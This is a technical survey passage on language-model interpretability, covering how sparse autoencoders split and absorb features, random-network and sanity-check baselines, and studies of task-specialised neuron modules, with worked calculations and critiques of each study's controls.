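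With so many latents, countless dictionaries could rebuild $x$, so the training loss also charges for activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. Many newer designs set the number of active latents directly. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number kept per token across a batch.

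The sparsity penalty is based on the assumption that a model represents more features in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions, and that only a few of them apply to any one token. If so, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations from a few directions at a time should contain the model's own features. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity.

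### How one latent becomes several

In feature splitting, training a larger dictionary on the same activations replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which happens often. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example from Bricken and colleagues, where a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters.

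The sparsity penalty helps to explain this, because it favours fewer active latents. A dictionary with one latent for punctuation and another for commas needs both to be active at every comma. If the direction for commas already includes the direction for punctuation, only the comma latent needs to be active. An SAE with a large enough dictionary can therefore replace the general latent with a set of specific ones that each include its direction.

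Part of the tree structure comes from how people draw the links. If they link each latent in the larger dictionary to the most similar latent in the smaller one, each one has exactly one parent, so the links form a set of trees whatever the data. Leask and colleagues instead linked all pairs above a similarity threshold, and found that some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one.

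They illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Suppose a model has independent features for three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents and use two for each object. An SAE with nine latents can learn every combination, such as "blue square", and use one for each object. If the original directions are perpendicular and all decoder directions have length 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. Between the two dictionaries, "blue" appears to split into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", like a branch of a taxonomy. But "blue square" belongs under "square" just as well. The model's features form a grid of colours and shapes, so the apparent tree is an artifact of the SAE.

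### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

The penalty can also distort a real hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens when one feature implies another. For example, being the token "short" implies starting with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short".

Let $a$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $b$ the direction for everything else about "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular. Leaving other features aside, the activation is $a$ for any other S word and $a + b$ for "short". The dictionary one would like has a latent for $a$ and a latent for $b$. Now consider this alternative:

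| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $a - b$ | $a$ |
| Latent 2 | $\sqrt{2}\,b$ | $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ |

For another S word, latent 1 is 1, latent 2 is 0, and the output is $a$. For "short", latent 1 is $(a - b)\cdot(a + b) = 1 - 1 = 0$, latent 2 is $\sqrt{2}$, and the output is $a + b$. Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, but the sparsity penalty on "short" is $2\lambda$ for the first and $1.41\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the second. The second dictionary's latent 1 is active for words that start with S, except "short". Chanin and colleagues call this effect feature absorption.

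The saving depends on $b$ occurring only with $a$. If $b$ sometimes occurred without $a$, latent 2 would add an unwanted $a$ and make the reconstruction less accurate. In a simulation with four artificial features and four latents, the SAE recovered all the features when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

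Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published. They asked the model for the first letters of words and trained linear probes to detect each letter. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for S but was inactive on "short", even though the probe detected the S. Instead, the word activated latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short". Latent 1085's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating latent 1085 also affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent, but this effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it.

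Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because a case counted only if the main latent was completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect.

A dictionary may therefore lack a clean latent for a general concept that the model represents. But absorption occurs only when one feature really implies another, and Chanin and colleagues suggest using the mismatch between encoder and decoder directions to find such hierarchies. This would detect real structure in the activations, though some of it would be trivial. For example, the first letter of "short" is a fact about one token, which the embedding could encode before any layer runs.

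### Whether a dictionary has a right size

Splitting would matter less if it stopped at some SAE size, leaving a final list of basic features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no item breaks down into others. They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly using eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents trained on the small GPT-2 model.

To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they inserted latents from a larger one into it. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had, and these worked only when they replaced similar latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". A larger dictionary therefore refines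 some of the smaller one's latents and also adds new ones, which would have no parents in a tree of splits.

To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, describing each latent as a combination of a few "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

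The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdowns leave out almost half of it. They also come from a second SAE with a sparsity constraint, which can merge and split concepts for the same reasons as the first. Still, the Einstein latent has several parents here and no obvious main one. If this is typical, latents are better described by overlapping attributes than by a taxonomy. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is right and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

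### Dictionaries with built-in levels

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective so that general latents survive in large dictionaries. Their SAE contains several nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, and each has to rebuild the activations without help from the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert^2$$

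Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. (The full loss has an additional technical term.) For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the innermost dictionary and the latent for "short" is in an outer one. If the "starts with S" latent were inactive on "short", the inner dictionary could not represent the S and its error would rise, which removes most of the benefit of absorption.

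With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. But its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that was inactive on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside latents for specific names.

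The levels are partly assumed. This SAE has five because Bussmann and colleagues chose five dictionary sizes. They also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which orders the latents gradually without fixed levels, but preferred fixed sizes because they scored slightly better. *Position* (2025), which argues for more consistent SAE features, says the objective is designed to encourage general or broadly important features in the inner dictionaries. But a feature can be important without being general. A latent enters an inner dictionary if it removes a lot of error, and a latent for one very common word might do that better than a latent for a rare but general concept.

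However, the loss does not link particular parents to particular children, such as "female words" to "Lily", so if the general latent is active whenever the specific one is, that is a finding about the activations. Such links would be more convincing if they recurred when researchers retrained the SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the nested objective does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

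Chanin and colleagues mention hierarchical sparse coding as another possible remedy for absorption. In its usual form, the designer supplies a tree, and a unit can be active only if its parent is. This would rule out absorption along the branches of the tree, but the tree would be assumed from the start.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

The studies of splitting and absorption used trained language models or artificial data, so they can't show how much of a dictionary depends on what the model learned. Heap and colleagues examined this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on the three kinds of random network described earlier (untrained, fully randomised, and randomised except for the embeddings). Each SAE had 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. As a further control,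 they fed the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

They scored 100 latents sampled from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the texts that most activated each latent and wrote a description of it. The model then received other texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the random-vector control were close to chance. A second test, in which the Llama model only had to identify texts that activate the latent, gave similar results.

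The random networks were also much closer to the trained one than to the control on measures of reconstruction, such as explained variance. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was largest in the smallest models and narrowed with size. One common measure, how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, is not useful for this comparison because a random network predicts text very badly even with its original activations.

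The explanation is probably that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent at layer 12 responded to the word "trainers" and one at layer 4 to "papers". Latents like these are easy to describe. A simple calculation shows why random layers need not destroy them. Suppose the embeddings are a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

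$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The sparse coefficients stay the same even though the directions differ, so fitting the SAE is much the same problem as before. In small simulations, random MLPs even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

A different measure did separate the networks. For each latent, let $p_i$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token $i$ in the texts where it is most active. The entropy

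$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

is 0 for a latent that responds only to "papers" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and their latents did not become more complex with depth. Unlike most of the probing curves, this evidence for depth ordering comes with an untrained baseline.

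Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. It was consistently high in the random-vector control, where latents respond to many tokens without any pattern that a description could capture. The two measures are more informative together. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens usually had worse descriptions. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, as one would expect if they represented abstract concepts.

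These experiments don't compare trees of latents. Splitting and absorption would be worth measuring in the same random networks, especially the one with trained embeddings. If those embeddings already encode first letters, a latent for "short" should absorb the "starts with S" feature even though the layers above are untrained.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B that kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder at random values, and the encoder largely determines when each latent is active. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder directions move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

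Soft-frozen SAEs almost matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on a test of descriptions similar to the one above, and 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that good scores don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the constraint still allows substantial learning. The fully frozen baselines are more informative, and they did clearly worse on some measures. Explained variance fell to about 0.6. On a test that edits single facts, such as the country Paris is in, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, while the trained SAE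 scored 0.72 to 0.74.

On one measure, though, even the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE. Both reached an accuracy of 0.70 when a probe used only the single best latent to identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance. This matters for hierarchies because researchers looking for a parent or child of a known concept also search the whole dictionary for the best match.

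Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. All four found mainly the most common ones. The features were independent and had no hierarchy, but a Matryoshka SAE still sorts its latents into inner and outer groups on such data. Real features are correlated, so the recovery rates may not apply to language models.

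### Lobes of features that occur together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for larger groups of latents within a single dictionary. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and recorded which latents were active in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped latents that tended to be active in the same blocks and checked whether the directions in each group also lay close together. They call the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain.

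The measure of co-occurrence that worked best was the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1 - p_A)\,p_B(1 - p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of blocks in which each latent is active, and $p_{AB}$ is the share in which both are. For example, if two latents are each active in 20 of 100 blocks and both are active in 10, $\phi$ is (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2)/0.16 = 0.375. If both were active in only the 4 blocks expected by chance, $\phi$ would be 0.

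With two groups, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. This apparent hierarchy may partly reflect the clustering method, which returns as many groups as requested. To find three groups, the method uses the same leading eigenvectors as for two, plus one more, so some nesting is likely in any data.

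Li and colleagues tested the match between co-occurrence and geometry in two ways. First, they grouped the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how well these groups agreed with the co-occurrence groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above a baseline in which the labels of the geometric groups were shuffled. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. Its performance was 74 standard deviations above a baseline that used random directions.

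Such numbers rule out chance but give little indication of how strong the relation is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak one is highly significant. The baselines also remove all structure from the geometry, so they can't distinguish structure the model computes from structure that word statistics would produce. Li and colleagues did not test an untrained network. Nava and Wyart's results suggest that word counts alone would produce part of the relation, because brackets and variable names, for instance, appear in the same files.

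Li and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tended to occur together at both layer 0 and layer 12. The relation was stronger at layer 12, which suggests that the layers contribute to it. Learned processing could explain the increase, but so could the mixing between tokens that attention does even with random weights. Repeating the analysis on Gemma with random layers and trained embeddings would separate the two explanations. Even if the lobes were much weaker with random layers, that would only show that the trained model's lobes are groups of directions that appear in the same kinds of text. Calling them modules would require evidence that ablating the code and mathematics lobe makes the model worse at code and mathematics but not at much else.

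## Groups of neurons specialised by task

Researchers look for modules in two ways. One way is to group a network's components by the weights between them, or by how often they are active together, and then work out what each group does. Grouping by activity produced the "lobes" for code and English text in Gemma, but researchers who start by grouping still have to show that the model depends on the groups. The other way is to choose some tasks, find the components each task needs, and compare the results. This avoids the problem, but it can only reveal divisions between the tasks researchers chose.

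### Modules in earlier networks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber identified the weights a network needs for a given task by training a mask that switches off as many weights as possible while preserving performance on that task. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Casper, Filan and colleagues also looked for modules. This early work found some modules that nobody had designed, but in image-recognition networks and LSTMs (an older kind of network for text), as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues note in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023).

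Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of neurons specialised by task in two transformers, T5 and Switch Transformer. They scored each MLP neuron on 576 yes-or-no distinctions by how well its activity alone predicted the answer. Of these, 529 were between two senses of a word, 39 were between true and false facts of a given type, and eight came from standard language tasks. The best neurons scored much higher in the trained models than in randomly initialised ones. In the trained models, the top 1% of neurons for one distinction also overlapped more with the top 1% for others of the same kind than with those for other kinds. In the random models, the overlap was about 1% both within and between kinds, as expected by chance.

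They then tested whether specialised neurons are concentrated in particular groups. Switch Transformer already divides some of its layers into experts, 16 per layer in this study. T5 doesn't, so they sorted its neurons into 16 groups per layer after training, without changing the model. In Switch Transformer, 22% of the experts were specialised for the language tasks, compared with 0.3% of groups drawn at random from the same neurons. For word senses, the figures were 35% for experts and 23% for random groups.

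The 23% for random groups is suspiciously high. The test assumes that the best neurons for each distinction fall into groups independently, but hundreds of word senses probably share some of their best neurons, and a random group that contains a few of these will look specialised. The causal evidence is more convincing. Disturbing 3% of the experts brought performance close to chance and did more damage than disturbing the same number of specialised neurons one by one.

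The experts' functions had largely settled after about 15% of training, but those of individual neurons settled only after about 75%. Zhang and colleagues infer that training first builds a coarse modular structure and then fills in the details. Averaging explains some of this gap, because an expert's score is the average of its neurons' scores. If those scores fluctuate independently, the average of 100 of them fluctuates only a tenth as much, so it seems to settle sooner. Tracking random groups of neurons of the same size would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

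### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

The fullest evidence for modules in large models comes from Han and colleagues. They used 46 tasks from four domains that each depend on a different network in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20, covering arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They counted a task for a model only if the model solved both versions of at least 60% of the task's problem pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

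Suppose a model is given "The keys on the table" and assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". To test whether a neuron contributes to this difference, researchers can run the model again, replace that neuron's activity with its value from "The key on the table", and measure how much the difference shrinks. This method, called patching, needs a separate run for every neuron, and the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million.

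Attribution patching estimates the effect for all neurons at once:

$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ on the original text, and $z_i'$ is its activity on the alternative. The metric $m$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the answer that fits the alternative. One run on each text gives all the activities, and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights) gives all the derivatives.

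For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and raising it by 1 would raise $m$ by 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. If "key" is the original and "keys" the alternative, both factors change sign and the score is still 0.6, so the neuron's scores add up over many pairs. A neuron gets a low score if it detects the plural but doesn't affect the verb, because its derivative is near zero, or if it affects the verb but has the same activity for both texts.

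A derivative accurately predicts only the effect of small changes. If $m$ has levelled off at the neuron's current activity, the score will be close to zero even if overwriting the neuron would change $m$ substantially. Han and colleagues therefore check the selected neurons by ablation.

The choice of what to measure limits the result more than the approximation does. The scores cover only MLP neurons at the last token before the answer, so they leave out attention heads and all computation at earlier tokens. They also capture only what differs between the two versions of a problem. A neuron that every addition problem needs scores zero if its activity is the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The method therefore can't detect whether several domains share such neurons.

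### Overlap within and between domains

Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap between two tasks (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

To see what chance would give, let each set contain a random share $p$ of all neurons. The two sets then have a share $p^2$ in common, and together they cover $2p - p^2$, so the expected overlap is

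$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

For $p = 0.001$, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05%. In the smallest model, where each task has 1,311 top neurons, two random sets of that size would share one or two neurons. An overlap of 3.0% corresponds to about 76 shared neurons, and 12.9% to about 300.

Tasks from different domains therefore overlap about sixty times as much as chance predicts. The concentration of important neurons in the middle and late layers may explain part of this, but even if every task drew its neurons from the same tenth of the model, the overlap expected by chance would be only 0.5%. The domains evidently share some neurons that carry information about the answer. Two tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons, so the modules are clear only when compared with each other.

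The separation also depends on the cut-off:

| Neurons kept per task | Expected by chance | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Han and colleagues point out that some of this decline is expected, because large sets overlap more by chance. But chance accounts for very little of it, since subtracting the chance overlap in the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. The domains differ in their few most influential neurons and overlap much more in the rest.

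The within-domain average includes some nearly identical tasks. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks form four pairs that differ only in whether the problem is written in digits or in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these". A stricter comparison would leave out such pairs and compare, say, arithmetic only with logic and code. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic shares more neurons with code than with physical reasoning, as one would expect if the model has nested modules in Simon's sense. But their main figures cover only the domain level.

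Han and colleagues also ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps without giving it the tasks' domains. The groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Because the researchers set the number of groups to four, this result supports which tasks belong together, but not that there are four groups. The comparison with the brain is also looser than it may seem, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The researchers assigned those tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network in general.

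Only the language neurons had a substantial presence in early layers. Han and colleagues see this as a hierarchy in which the model parses the text and then passes it to the reasoning systems. At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. In several language tasks, the two versions differ in their last word, as in "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", so activity at the last token differs between them from the embedding onwards. In "132 − 129 =", the last token is the same in both versions, so its activity can differ only after attention has brought in information from the numbers. Span length similarly distorted the order of tasks in BERT.

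### What the ablations remove

To test the neurons' causal role, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another, replaced their values with those from the alternative version of the problem it was solving. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. All six models showed this pattern. The within-domain loss was 32.0 points for formal reasoning, 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning, where the difference from the cross-domain loss was not statistically significant.

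These values push the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information, which damage to a brain doesn't do. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other kinds of ablation, which set the neurons to their average activity or to zero. Each cell below gives the loss in percentage points on tasks from the same domain, then on tasks from other domains.

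| Domain of the ablated neurons | Values from the alternative problem | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The domains stay separate with all three ablation methods, so the choice of method doesn't create the pattern. The physical and social groups are selective, but the model depends on them much less than the headline figures suggest. Without their contribution, it gets nearly as many physical and social problems right as before. Either other neurons carry the same information, or the top 0.1% of neurons is only a small part of what these tasks need.

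Han and colleagues also tried a much larger ablation, setting the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero and asking Qwen how a rubber band changes after days in a hot car. Without the language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, whereas without the physical-reasoning neurons it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This looks very much like the contrast between patients with different brain injuries, although the example is a single question.

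### The GPT-2 and prompt-similarity controls

Tasks in one domain share a vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning. To control for this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). GPT-2 solved 77% of the language pairs but at most 9% of the pairs in any reasoning domain, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its overlaps separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the modules depend on the ability to solve the tasks and don't come from the data or the method.

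GPT-2's effect was weaker than that of any large model, but by less than the order of magnitude the supplement describes. Its within-domain overlap was 2.67 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 times in the two large models with the lowest ratios. Its standardised effect size was 0.37, about half the smallest value among the large models (0.68). Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57 and its effect size to 0.17, which is stronger evidence for the supplement's conclusion.

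GPT-2 is also hard to compare with the other models because it is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller, was trained on different data, and was not trained to follow instructions. If a model gives the same answer to both versions of a problem, the change between them has little effect on its output, so attribution patching has little to measure. Low overlap among tasks that GPT-2 can't do may therefore reflect noisy scores.

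Neither the paper nor its supplement includes an untrained network with the same architecture as the large models. That control would show how much overlap the wording alone produces. Even when the weights are random, a neuron's score depends on which words change and which answers the metric compares. In arithmetic tasks, the changed words and the answers are both numbers, so these tasks might share some neurons even in a network that can't add. A partly trained version of one of the six models that has learned grammar but can't yet solve the reasoning problems would be more useful still, because it would have the same size and design as the finished model, unlike GPT-2.

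The other control compares neuron overlap with the similarity of the prompts. Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways, from counts of shared words to a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, and clustered the tasks by each measure. None of these clusterings matched the four domains nearly as well as the one based on neurons. The sentence model came closest, scoring 0.39 against 0.78 for the neurons, and the embeddings of Qwen's input tokens scored 0.04.

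After correcting for prompt similarity, two tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than expected, by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with the three simpler measures but only 0.14 with the sentence model. This drop is hard to interpret. Similarity of meaning may explain much of the overlap between tasks. But the sentence model's similarity scores may also reflect whether two prompts call for the same kind of reasoning, in which case the correction removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

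Prompt format is another possible source of overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the nine social tasks use a similar one. If the template matters, those three should overlap more with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do. The existing data would be enough to test this.

Training doesn't penalise neural activity, so Han and colleagues also infer that specialisation can arise without a brain's energy constraints. They suggest that models develop separate groups of neurons because tasks would otherwise interfere with each other, both when a text requires several kinds of reasoning at once and when training adjusts the weights. The overlaps are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

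### Is there a language network?

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a localizer, which compares the activity that sentences produce with the activity that lists of non-words produce. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to the two kinds of text and ablated them. Every model lost much of its language ability, while ablating random units did far less damage. The same approach found units specialised for the kind of reasoning associated with the brain's multiple demand network in only three models, and units specialised for social inference in only four.

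Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) dispute the language result in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some neurons have activity up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and a method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to select them. Even rounding the values of these neurons can severely degrade a model's performance, so setting them to zero would do so whether or not they have anything to do with language. Random units are a poor control because a random sample will contain few such neurons. A better control would use units with the same typical level of activity as the selected ones.

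The objection doesn't apply to all of Han and colleagues' results, because they mainly replaced neurons' activity with values the model produces on similar text. Their interventions also did little harm in other domains, whereas damage to essential outlier neurons should have affected every domain.

Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits, which consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs. They estimated each connection's importance with a refined form of attribution patching that uses derivatives at several points between the two inputs. They then kept the smallest set of top connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when everything else receives activity from the alternative text. If $m$ is the full model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score on the alternative text and $m_C$ the circuit's score, the preserved share is

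$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

For instance, if the margin in favour of "are" is 0.8 for the full model, −0.7 for the alternative text and 0.6 for the circuit, then $F$ = 1.3/1.5, or about 87%. This is a stricter standard than ablation alone, because the circuit must be sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

Hanna and colleagues compared task circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested linguistic form, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five required reasoning or knowledge, such as keeping track of objects in boxes and naming a country's capital. The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks, 0.11 between those for two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups. If each circuit contained a random 2% of the connections, the expected overlap would be about 0.01. The circuits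 therefore share far more connections than expected by chance, but almost as many across the two groups as within them. Hanna and colleagues found no single language network by this measure.

Testing each task's circuit on other tasks gave a clearer division. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on the rest, while circuits for the remaining tasks did better on those tasks than on formal ones. A count of shared connections gives them all equal weight, but two circuits can share few connections and still have the most important ones in common.

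Different cut-offs may explain most of the contrast with Han and colleagues' results. The circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, and the ratio of formal overlap to overlap between groups was 0.15/0.11, or about 1.4. Han and colleagues' ratio falls to 2.1 when they keep 1% of neurons and to 1.4 when they keep 5%. A connection is also a coarser unit than a neuron. Two tasks can use the same connection into an MLP but rely on different neurons inside it, which would raise the overlap between unrelated tasks.

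The five formal tasks are quite varied, so low overlap between them doesn't rule out shared neurons for something narrower. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, reports such sharing for grammatical agreement. (De Varda and Fedorenko worked on both this study and the one with 46 tasks, so the two are not fully independent.) The evidence is therefore good for a group of neurons that handles agreement, but much weaker for a single network that handles every aspect of linguistic form.

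### Modules and levels found by clustering

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for modules without choosing tasks in advance in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They recorded the activity of the neurons in three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts of many kinds. Their algorithm sorts neurons and texts into $K$ modules at the same time. If module $k$ contains the neurons $U_k$ and the texts $S_k$, and $A_{ij}$ is the normalised activity of neuron $i$ on text $j$, the algorithm looks for high average activity within modules:

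$$\xi = \frac{\sum_{k} \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_{k} |U_k|\,|S_k|}$$

It multiplies this by a score that rewards modules of similar size, and moves neurons and texts one at a time to whichever module gives the best result until nothing changes.

The modules are "decoupled" because the method allows each neuron and each text to belong to only one module. Yu and colleagues imposed this rule to simplify the problem, but it hides the kind of sharing that Han and colleagues measured. Yu and colleagues also show that each group of neurons is most active on its own group of texts. The algorithm maximises this activity, so it would find a weaker version of the same pattern in random numbers.

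A better test is whether the modules predict something the algorithm didn't use. Yu and colleagues described each text by the average activity of every module and trained a linear classifier to predict its category, such as mathematics or translation. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for modules from k-means, a standard clustering method. With 20 modules, the figures were 82% and 79%. The method captures information about topics, but so does k-means. The main experiments don't ablate any modules, so they can't show that the model needs them.

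The claim of a hierarchy is based on comparing separate runs with different numbers of modules. With ten modules, one is about algorithmic programming and one about writing. With 20, there are several programming modules, including one for debugging, and the writing module is replaced by modules for creative, formal and professional writing. Language models named the modules based on the texts that most activate each one. Asking for more groups will nearly always produce narrower ones, as also happens with the latents of sparse autoencoders, and the method doesn't require the small groups to fit inside the large ones. Whether they do is easy to check. If almost all the neurons in the creative writing module were also in the earlier writing module, that would support a hierarchy, since only about a tenth would be there by chance if the ten modules were equal in size.

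Sun, Lu and colleagues relied more on human categories in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026). They grouped SAE latents in Gemma and Llama models by how the latents respond to different tasks, and called the groups parcels, after the regions on a map of the brain. They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the best combined score for tight clusters, accurate descriptions and little repetition. They then linked the parcels to cognitive abilities from the research literature and arranged the abilities in four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application.

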